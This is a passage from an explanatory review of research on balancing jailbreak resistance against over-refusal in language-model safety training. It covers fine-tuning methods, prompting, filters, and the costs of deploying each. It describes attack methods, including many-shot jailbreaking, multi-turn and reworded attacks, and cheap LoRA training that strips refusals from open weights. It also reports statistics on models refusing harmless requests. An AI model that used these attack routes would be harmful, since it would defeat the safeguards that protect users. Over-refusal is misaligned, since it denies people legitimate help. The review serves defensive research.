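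For a harmful dilemma, the training answer discusses the ethics without endorsing the harmful act or describing how to carry it out. For a harmless one, it helps as usual. For example, if asked whether it could ever be right to break into a neighbour's house, the model might discuss emergencies and property rights but not how to get past the lock.

The table compares ERR with three other defences. Circuit Breaker and RepBend alter the hidden states that harmful requests produce, and RATIONAL fine-tunes a model on reasoning about safety. Each figure is an unweighted average of three tests. ASR covers the paper's own attack and two others, over-refusal covers three collections of harmless prompts, and accuracy covers general knowledge, school mathematics and programming.

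| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Over-refusal | Accuracy | Mistral 7B: ASR | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 17.3% | 79.4% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 61.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | 9.0% | 51.0% | 73.8% | 8.0% | 35.7% | 61.1% |
| RATIONAL | 1.0% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 2.3% | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| RepBend | 11.7% | 11.0% | 78.3% | 13.0% | 12.0% | 62.1% |
| ERR | 0.3% | 33.7% | 78.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 57.6% |
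| ERR, trained on full conversations | 0.3% | 8.7% | 74.3% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 54.7% |

ERR nearly matches or beats RATIONAL's protection, with far less over-refusal and a smaller loss of accuracy. The choice between ERR and RepBend is less clear. On Mistral, RepBend lets through more attacks but preserves accuracy, whereas ERR loses four to seven points. Training on full conversations from the paper's attack lowered over-refusal on Llama to half the original model's rate but raised it further on Mistral.

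Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61% to 56% with ERR and to 51% with the version trained on full conversations. Chua and colleagues say that ERR has no alignment tax when the harm score is zero, which is true of the formula. But given the size of these drops, the safety matrices were evidently still affecting some ordinary questions, either because the probe gave those questions a score above zero or because the developers had set a minimum strength.

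The probe also gave uncertain scores on unfamiliar attacks. In a separate test on four attacks, probes trained at layer 12, where ERR reads the harm score, gave an average harm probability of 0.33. Probes at layer 24 gave 0.77, but that is too late for the safety matrices, which use the score in layers 16 to 23. ERR still stopped almost all attempts using the two unfamiliar attacks in the main comparison, so even a partly applied correction may be enough. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same answers with ordinary LoRA, so it is unclear how much the probe adds.

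*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) takes the opposite approach and spreads safety training more widely across the network. Over-refusal rose slightly in Gemma 2 2B and stayed the same or fell slightly in the other models tested.

### Teaching a model to refuse only part of a topic

A developer may want a model to refuse propaganda but still answer questions about an election. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction. They work for Multiverse Computing, so the company is reporting on its own method.

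The researchers generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and had the model write its own refusals by adding an instruction to refuse. After one attempt per prompt, a fifth of the prompts had no usable refusal. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%. The retries were meant to keep the prompts that the model was least likely to refuse, which a simpler procedure would have discarded.

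Training on these refusals alone again increased both protection and over-refusal. The model refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests, up from 9.5%. Harmful answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training data covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%, so it had mostly become unwilling to answer.

The researchers then added harmless counterparts of the manipulative requests. For example, a request for a misleading leaflet about a candidate might be paired with a request for a neutral summary of the candidate's record. Training raised the probability of the refusal on harmful examples, and on harmless ones it penalised the model for departing from its original predictions, without prescribing new answers.

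Training on about 5,000 of these counterparts cut refusals of harmless requests in a separate set of pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. For every 100 prompts of each kind, the model answered about 29 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. The test pairs came from an earlier set of political prompts, and the researchers had not fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training data.

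López-Ávila and colleagues also lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% by replacing harmless answers from another model with the target model's own, after checking that these were not refusals. Harmful answers rose modestly. Because the researchers changed both the source of the answers and the checking, they can't say which one helped.

Adding nearly 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording lowered over-refusal. The effect on safety is unclear because the paper's main text reports that harmful answers fell compared with refusal-only training, while a figure caption reports that they rose from near zero. All the main experiments use one topic, one model and one random seed.

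ThinkSafe, the method they started from, did better on general safety. They report that its published results for the same model average 5.6% harmful answers on the three safety tests, with only 1.2% of XSTest prompts refused. ThinkSafe's training covers many kinds of harm, so it suits a general assistant better, but it would not teach a model which political requests a particular organisation wants it to refuse.

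### Correcting the model's own attempts

Training on self-written answers still rewards every word of a fixed text, even though only a few words may decide whether the model refuses. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write a fresh answer during training. A frozen copy of the model, with an added instruction to be safe (or to be helpful, if the prompt is harmless), predicts each next word of that answer. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

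Training changes almost nothing where the two already agree. On harmful prompts they disagreed most within the first ten tokens, especially over openings such as "Sure", so training mainly changes those tokens. In five reasoning models, Fu and colleagues report that this method balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on the model's own saved answers, with the largest gains in the smallest models.

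The method works only if the added instruction makes the frozen copy noticeably safer. The researchers tested 30 instructions by counting how many unsafe answers each one turned into safe ones. In three models, the instructions that made more answers safe also produced safer models after training, without a matching rise in over-refusal. The method could replace SFT where lost reasoning is the main drawback, and refusals with longer reasoning partly do the same.

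### Fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks

Over-refusal fell in an experiment on defending against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving so that the model continues the pattern. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples that mixed these attacks with ordinary conversations.

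They also tested input sanitisation, a defence that needs no training. The company hosting the model removes the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so an attacker has to imitate them. The table gives the share of answers to the longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

| Attack aims for | Original model | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
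|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful answers, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful answers, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults to the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation alone was enough for the harmful questions, but the insults required fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also protects a model that anyone can download, where the developer can't control the input.

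Ackerman and Panickssery then tested the model on 200 harmless but alarming prompts and 200 harmful ones from OR-Bench. The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of the harmless prompts and at least as many of the harmful ones. Its MT-Bench score was 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance.

Over-refusal fell, probably because many of the attacks in the training data called for a helpful answer. When the examples in the prompt showed an assistant insulting people, the model was trained to reply politely to an ordinary request, so the attack format alone didn't predict refusal. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a version without the insult examples.

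The training had a cost that the standard tests did not detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in ordinary conversations and preferred the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the original's explanatory style. Claude did prefer the fine-tuned model's refusals, which were less generic. The study tested only one kind of jailbreak, so the improvement may not extend to others.

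### Moral instructions in the prompt

A developer can also add moral instructions to the prompt instead of changing the weights. Thomas and colleagues tried ten prompting methods on four models from 2025. Each cell below shows the ASR on WildJailbreak, followed by the share of benign prompts refused.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 48.7% / 3.0% | 10.0% / 29.3% | 74.1% / 1.0% | 69.1% / 1.0% |
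| Role of a safety-conscious assistant | 30.0% / 3.3% | 11.1% / 26.7% | 31.0% / 7.5% | 20.8% / 9.2% |
| Weighing stated values | 31.0% / 4.0% | 5.0% / 32.5% | 55.0% / 3.0% | 11.0% / 31.0% |
| Five examples with reasoning | 37.5% / 1.7% | 11.1% / 20.0% | 9.2% / 19.2% | 29.2% / 2.5% |
| Thought experiment | 15.6% / 4.4% | 10.0% / 35.0% | 15.9% / 8.9% | 22.2% / 8.9% |

No prompt was best for every model. Asking Claude to weigh stated values gave it the lowest ASR in the study, 5%, but it then refused about a third of the benign prompts, up from 29% with a plain instruction. The thought experiment worked well on GPT-4.1 and Gemini but used about 7,000 tokens per answer, more than ten times as many as the safety-conscious role. The five examples came from WildJailbreak itself, so they may help less against unfamiliar attacks.

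Thomas and colleagues single out the safety-conscious role as an efficient choice. Across the four models, it significantly improved safety on harmful prompts, with no significant change on benign ones. But their test lets changes in opposite directions cancel out. Refusals of benign prompts fell slightly for Claude but rose from 1.0% to 7.5% for Gemini and from 1.0% to 9.2% for DeepSeek, increases that a developer using either model would notice.

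The moral content of the prompts seems to have mattered less than the mention of safety. When the researchers changed the role to a "typical reasonable adult", GPT-4.1's ASR rose from 30% to 40%. When they replaced conformity with hedonism in the prompt about values, the ASR barely changed, from 31% to 30%, and benign refusals stayed at 4%. They tested these changes only on GPT-4.1.

### Which remedies improve both measures?

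When a study tests harmful and harmless prompts of the same kind, $d'$ shows whether a remedy has made the model better at telling them apart. The values below are calculated from the published refusal rates. The baseline is the plain instruction for the prompting methods and the model trained without the harmless counterparts for the political pairs.

| Remedy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ |
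|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless political counterparts, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% → 87.7% | 32.9% → 4.2% | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| Safety-conscious role, GPT-4.1 | 51.3% → 70.0% | 3.0% → 3.3% | 1.9 → 2.4 |
| Five examples with reasoning, DeepSeek | 30.9% → 70.8% | 1.0% → 2.5% | 1.8 → 2.5 |
| Weighing stated values, Claude | 90.0% → 95.0% | 29.3% → 32.5% | 1.8 → 2.1 |
| Weighing stated values, DeepSeek | 30.9% → 89.0% | 1.0% → 31.0% | 1.8 → 1.7 |

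The last row clearly shows a move along the trade-off. The prompt about values cut DeepSeek's ASR from 69% to 11%, but DeepSeek became no better at recognising harm. Five examples with reasoning stopped fewer attacks but caused far fewer needless refusals. The small gain for Claude could be due to chance, because Thomas and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once and collected about 214 answers from each.

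The harmless political counterparts produced the largest rise in $d'$, but they let through a few more harmful requests. Fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaks lowered both harmful answers and over-refusal. So did ERR on Llama when its training included full conversations, but the MMLU score fell by ten points. On Mistral, both versions of ERR gave much better protection, with some increase in over-refusal and some loss of accuracy. Safe-completions improved both safety and helpfulness in OpenAI's own tests, but those tests measured neither ASR on a jailbreak benchmark nor the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

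The fine-tuning methods with the best results train on harmful prompts paired with harmless ones of the same form, whether dilemmas, political requests or long prompts full of examples, and give the harmless ones helpful answers. This fits the earlier finding that a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse prompts because of their form. However, plain ERR also used such pairs and still doubled over-refusal on Llama, so they don't guarantee a good result.

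## What does the trade-off mean for someone deploying a model?

When attacks are rare, almost all the extra refusals affect people who meant no harm. In the example below, training on hard jailbreaks prevents 94 harmful answers a day and adds about 278,000 wrong refusals. Whether a deployer should accept that depends on how much damage a harmful answer does, how common attackers are, and whether a filter outside the model could stop the same attacks with fewer wrong refusals.

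### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day: 1,000 jailbreaks, 10,000 benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, and 989,000 ordinary benign prompts. These shares are invented. The table applies the rates that Gupta and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before further training, after training on hard jailbreaks alone (Hard), and after training on the same jailbreaks mixed with benign prompts that resemble them (Hard-Mixed).

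| Outcome per day | Original model | Hard | Hard-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 115 | 21 | 51 |
| Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts refused | 2,240 | 8,380 | 4,900 |
| Plain benign prompts refused | 44,505 | 316,480 | 141,427 |
| All wrong refusals | 46,745 | 324,860 | 146,327 |
| Extra refusals per prevented success | – | about 2,960 | about 1,560 |

About 97% of the extra refusals are of plain requests, because plain requests make up nearly all the traffic. The rise in their refusal rate from 4.5% to 32.0% therefore affects the total far more than the most alarming figure in the study, the Hard model's refusal of 83.8% of benign prompts shaped like jailbreaks.

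This can change which training set looks best. Random-Mixed, which used randomly chosen jailbreaks, refused far fewer of the jailbreak-shaped prompts than Hard-Mixed, but slightly more of the plain ones (16.7% against 14.3%). With this traffic, it would cause about 3,370 extra refusals for each successful attack it prevented, more than either model in the table.

The trade-off also depends on the jailbreak test. On WildGuardMix, the study's second collection, Hard-Mixed lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 3.2% to 2.9%. It would therefore prevent three successful jailbreaks a day, with about 33,000 refusals for each one prevented, while Hard would prevent 29, with about 9,600 refusals for each. A difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance, so the figure of 33,000 is very uncertain. Still, a deployer who had seen only the WildJailbreak results would be too confident that mixing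 in harmless prompts leads to fewer refusals per jailbreak prevented.

### Benchmark prompts are not ordinary traffic

The calculation is also only reliable if real users' requests resemble the test prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its prompts are artificial, do not come from records of real malicious or vulnerable users, and do not test sustained conversations. Most of the tests described here have similar limits.

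Ordinary traffic probably includes more requests for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas than a safety collection's harmless prompts do. Suppose each version of the model refuses only a tenth of the plain requests at the same rate as the test prompts, and never refuses the rest. The number of extra refusals per successful jailbreak prevented then falls to about 355 for Hard and 193 for Hard-Mixed. Refusal rates can differ that much between kinds of prompt. One of Coalson and Hong's trained models answered nearly all everyday instructions but less than a third of XSTest's harmless questions.

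Real attackers also differ from the test. Many will type a plain harmful request, which the original model already refuses almost every time, while others will spend days disguising one. The published rates show which quantities matter, but a deployer needs rates from its own traffic before deciding.

### How harm and the share of attackers change the answer

Let $a$ be the share of requests that are jailbreaks, $\Delta\text{ASR}$ the fall in their success rate, and $\Delta F$ the rise in the refusal rate averaged over all harmless requests. Training is worthwhile if one successful jailbreak does more damage than $h^*$ wrong refusals, where

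$$h^* = \frac{(1-a)\,\Delta F}{a\,\Delta\text{ASR}}$$

For Hard-Mixed, $\Delta F$ is about 0.0997 and $\Delta\text{ASR}$ is 0.064. With one jailbreak per thousand requests, $h^*$ is 999 × 0.0997 ÷ 0.064, or about 1,560. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of jailbreaks, keeping the same mix of harmless requests. Its last column applies the calculation to the further jailbreak successes prevented by choosing Hard over Hard-Mixed.

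| Jailbreaks among all requests | Original → Hard-Mixed | Original → Hard | Hard-Mixed → Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,600 | 29,600 | 59,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,560 | 2,960 | 5,950 |
| 1 in 100 | 154 | 293 | 590 |
| 1 in 10 | 14 | 27 | 54 |

If one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt, a deployer should keep the original model if they would accept fewer than 1,560 refusals of harmless requests to prevent one successful jailbreak, use Hard-Mixed if they would accept between 1,560 and 5,950, and use Hard only if they would accept more. Hard averages 2,960 refusals per jailbreak prevented, but that average is misleading here because Hard-Mixed already prevents 64 of those jailbreaks with fewer refusals each. Preventing the other 30 takes about 5,950 refusals each.

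If a wrong refusal costs the company ten cents in lost goodwill, for example, Hard-Mixed saves more than it costs once the average successful jailbreak does more than $156 of damage. Tricking a homework helper into writing a rude poem would do far less damage than that. Either kind of training might be justified for a model that could give a novice real help with a poison, even if very few people attack it.

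A deployer should do this calculation separately for each kind of request it cares about, because averages hide how much the harm from an answer or a refusal varies. The attack success rate counts an insult the same as working instructions for a weapon, so a small drop in the most dangerous category may matter more than a large drop elsewhere. Similarly, someone refused an answer about weedkiller can reword the question, but someone asking which medicines are dangerous together may give up and guess.

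### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

The 2.1% success rate for Hard is for one attempt per prompt. If every attempt had the same probability $p$ of success, whatever happened on the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.021$ and $k = 20$, that is about 35%. The same formula gives 65% for Hard-Mixed and 91% for the original model.

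Suppose the 1,000 daily jailbreak attempts come from 50 people who make 20 each. Hard training cuts the number of harmful answers by 82%, but the number of people who get at least one falls by 62%, from about 46 to about 17. If an attacker needs only one harmful answer, the number of people who get one is the better measure.

Some prompts are much more likely to work than others, so real attempts are not independent. When Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of their 5,000 jailbreaks, more than half of the prompts never produced a harmful answer, while more than 200 produced one at least 60% of the time. The published distribution implies an average harmful rate of roughly 10%. If every prompt had the same 10% rate, only about six of the 5,000 would have failed all 64 times. With 20 attempts per prompt, the formula predicts at least one success on 88% of the prompts, but the published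 distribution implies fewer than 40%.

Repeating a failed prompt therefore achieves less than the formula suggests. In the final tests, the model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would only produce the same answer.

But attackers can also change the wording, borrow a prompt that worked for someone else, or lead up to the request over several messages. Someone who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation and found that closed models ranked differently on the two. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, but the practical advice is sound, because a model that refuses 20 separate prompts may still comply during a 20-message conversation.

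### Does the protection last when a customer fine-tunes the model again?

A model's protection against harmful requests often does not survive further fine-tuning by a customer, even if the customer's data are harmless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on three tasks in turn, with 5,000 examples per task: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B.

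Attacks on Llama succeeded 10.4% of the time when it was trained on science questions first, and 47.7% of the time on average when it was trained on them last. A deployer who has tested one fine-tuning job therefore can't assume that the same data will be equally safe on a model that someone has already adapted.

The researchers then tried replay, mixing the same 500 safety examples into the data for every new task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were jailbreak-shaped benign prompts with helpful answers. One version trained the model to give the supplied answers, as in ordinary SFT. Another, called distillation, trained it to keep its predictions on those examples close to the original chat model's. A third did both. The table shows averages over three task orders.

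| Further training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: harmless XSTest prompts refused | Llama: ASR | Llama: harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Three tasks, no safety examples | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| With replay of the supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

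The best version of moral SFT depends on the model a deployer starts with. Distillation kept Llama about as safe as before, with no increase in refusals on XSTest. Mistral was much less safe to begin with, and distillation mostly left it that way. Distillation also preserves excessive caution. The original Llama refused 72.4% of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, and the model trained with distillation refused 74.9%. If moral SFT has already produced a good balance, distillation is the obvious way to try to keep it, whereas replaying refusals could push the model further towards refusing.

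Replaying the supplied answers raised Mistral's refusals on those hard OR-Bench prompts from 13.0% to 66.4%. This may be partly because the safety data contained no plain, alarming-sounding question with a helpful answer. Its harmful requests were plainly worded, and its harmless ones looked like jailbreaks. In a further test of both methods on two task orders, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered these refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate by one to six points.

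A customer who checked only the new tasks would not notice any of this. Mistral's average coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including training without safety examples.

Repairing a model that a customer has already fine-tuned without safety data is less reliable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the finished LoRA weights to keep them closer to the direction of the developer's safety training. It lowered Llama's attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original 5.8%. At the same setting, Mistral became slightly less safe.

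These experiments used plain harmful requests to test the safety training that developers had given their models. They don't show how long jailbreak resistance gained from a few hundred added examples would last. Resistance from so few examples might wear off faster, since later training can change the same weights, but this would need to be tested directly.

A different training method for the new task may also help. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and tested the resulting models with five jailbreaks. They report that the methods differed little in safety with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but diverged at 200,000 to 400,000. On school mathematics, the ASR rose most steeply with SFT and DPO. It stayed lowest with ORPO, which combines SFT with a comparison between a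 preferred and a rejected answer.

The evidence for ranking the methods is weaker than that summary suggests. After training on school mathematics, ORPO had the lowest ASR of the six methods (6.8%), averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, followed by SFT (8.5%). A method that penalises departures from the original model had the highest (11.5%). On the other three subjects, the differences were within the margins of error. ORPO and DPO also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which SFT did not receive, so ORPO's advantage may come from the extra safety data.

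A model may also look safer because of the random seed used in training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two sets of harmless instructions, repeating each run five times with different seeds. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions. Harmful compliance rose in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, with the same model, data and settings.

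The same fine-tuned model gave different scores when the researchers repeated the test. In one published example, it responded with a rebuke when the user requested an attack on foreign students, then wrote the attack when the user asked again. So a single before-and-after comparison could make a useless safety measure look effective.

Fraser and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did much less damage when they kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones the model had written itself, probably because those answers require smaller changes to the weights. This method is little use to a customer who wants to teach the model something it can't yet do, but it could help one who mainly wants a consistent format.

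### Training compared with filters outside the model

A filter is a separate classifier that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what looks harmful. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model less accurate or more likely to refuse requests that the filter lets through. The company can adjust the filter within hours of discovering a new attack, without retraining the model, and can make it stricter for new accounts than for a hospital.

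Filters also block some harmless requests, and the traffic example can be used to compare them with training. Hard-Mixed prevents 64 of the 115 daily successes. A filter that stopped as many would cause fewer wrong refusals than Hard-Mixed if it blocked less than about 10% of the harmless requests. For a filter that matched Hard, which prevents 94, the limit is about 28%. A hypothetical filter that stops 80% of the successes and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests would prevent 92 successes a day, with about 109 wrong blocks for each one prevented. That is a far lower ratio than with either kind of training, but the filter would still block almost 10,000 harmless requests a day.

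The comparison favours filters partly because Gupta and colleagues' models became so cautious. *WildTeaming at Scale* used far more data and achieved a low attack success rate with hardly any increase in over-refusal. A filter would have little advantage over such training in avoiding over-refusal.

A filter adds computation and delay to every request, and attackers can learn to disguise requests to evade it. An existing jailbreak got past the filter that Wang, Hughes and colleagues built to block help with bomb-making. Using both defences helps most when they miss different attacks. If the hypothetical filter also caught 80% of the 51 jailbreaks a day that succeed against Hard-Mixed, about ten a day would get through, but many more would if the same disguises fooled both the model and the filter.

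Safeguards on commercial models vary widely in strength. The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. The test covers each product's safeguards as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of filters.

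When a developer releases a model's weights, training is the only one of the two defences that stays with the model, because anyone running the model can leave out a filter published alongside it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts, whereas a downloaded model has no such filter and nobody can revoke access to it.

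Training is not a strong defence against someone who has the weights either. Fraser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which cheap LoRA training on harmful examples cut refusals in Llama 2 chat models from 100% to about 1%. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that longer refusals made a different attack on the weights much harder, but they did not test longer refusals against further fine-tuning. Moral SFT on an open-weight model therefore mainly protects against people who use it through someone else's app and can change only the prompt. The company running that app has the weights and controls the traffic, so it can combine training with filters.

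After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, it complied with harmful requests less often, while the open models did not. They suspect that OpenAI adds protection during fine-tuning or screens the answers afterwards. Outsiders can't tell which, so we can learn little from the result about what fine-tuning did to the weights.

### How companies handle the choice now

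Public scores increasingly combine harmful compliance with over-refusal. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a safety index on 1 December 2026, with help from Nvidia and Microsoft. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common adversarial techniques. One of the four is a version of *FORTRESS* (2025), in which experts wrote adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless one.

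The index score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies the weighting on the grounds that the index covers harms almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and offences against children. The index leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

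The weight given to each rate can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 90%. With equal weights, B leads by 87.5 to 79. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, A leads by 88.5 to 86.25. These weights are made up for illustration, and no single weighting can suit both a public chatbot and an internal tool for chemists. A deployer should look up the two rates separately and combine them according to the share of attackers among its own users.

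Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It distinguishes refusals the model writes from those the provider's interface returns. This distinction matters for judging training, because a closed model could score well on the index if a filter blocks requests before the model answers. Every refusal by an open model in the test comes from its weights, so a higher score for a closed model doesn't mean its refusal training is better.

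Whether refusals come from the model or from a filter in the provider's interface also affects what a customer is buying. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's own refusals, as the replay experiments show. A filter should still work after fine-tuning, as long as the customer keeps using that interface and the provider applies the filter to customised models.

How strict the safeguards should be also depends on what the model could help an attacker do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and on how they test them. Where misuse could be that serious, preventing one successful attack justifies many wrong refusals. A company deploying a small model to answer questions about train times might reasonably accept weaker safeguards to avoid wrong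 refusals.

### What to measure before and after tuning

A deployer should run the same tests on the original and the tuned model, with the same judge, system prompt and settings. These measurements cover the main ways that the figures above could mislead:

- Refusals in a random sample of the service's own harmless traffic, with people checking the labels. The sample has to be large. If the model refuses none of 300 requests, the true rate could still be about 1%, or nearly 10,000 wrong refusals a day in the example.
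- The ASR and the refusal rate on matched harmful and harmless prompts, both plainly worded and written like jailbreaks. Some attacks and subjects should be absent from the training data. The deployer can then calculate $d'$ to see whether the model has become better at telling the two apart or only more cautious.
- The share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves within a fixed number of attempts, such as 20. The attempts should include reworded prompts and conversations of several messages, and the test should cover every temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks words) that users can choose.
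- Accuracy on the service's real tasks, question by question, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
- Results from several training runs with different random seeds. Fraser and colleagues argue that five runs of one model can be worth more than single runs of five models. Anyone who can afford only one run should treat small differences as unproven.
- All the safety results with the outside filters off and then on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, urges AI companies to publish tests from before and after they add safeguards. For a deployer, the first set shows what would remain if an attacker got past the filter, and the second shows what users will actually experience.
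- The same measurements again after every later round of fine-tuning, including rounds on harmless data, and whenever the provider replaces the underlying model.
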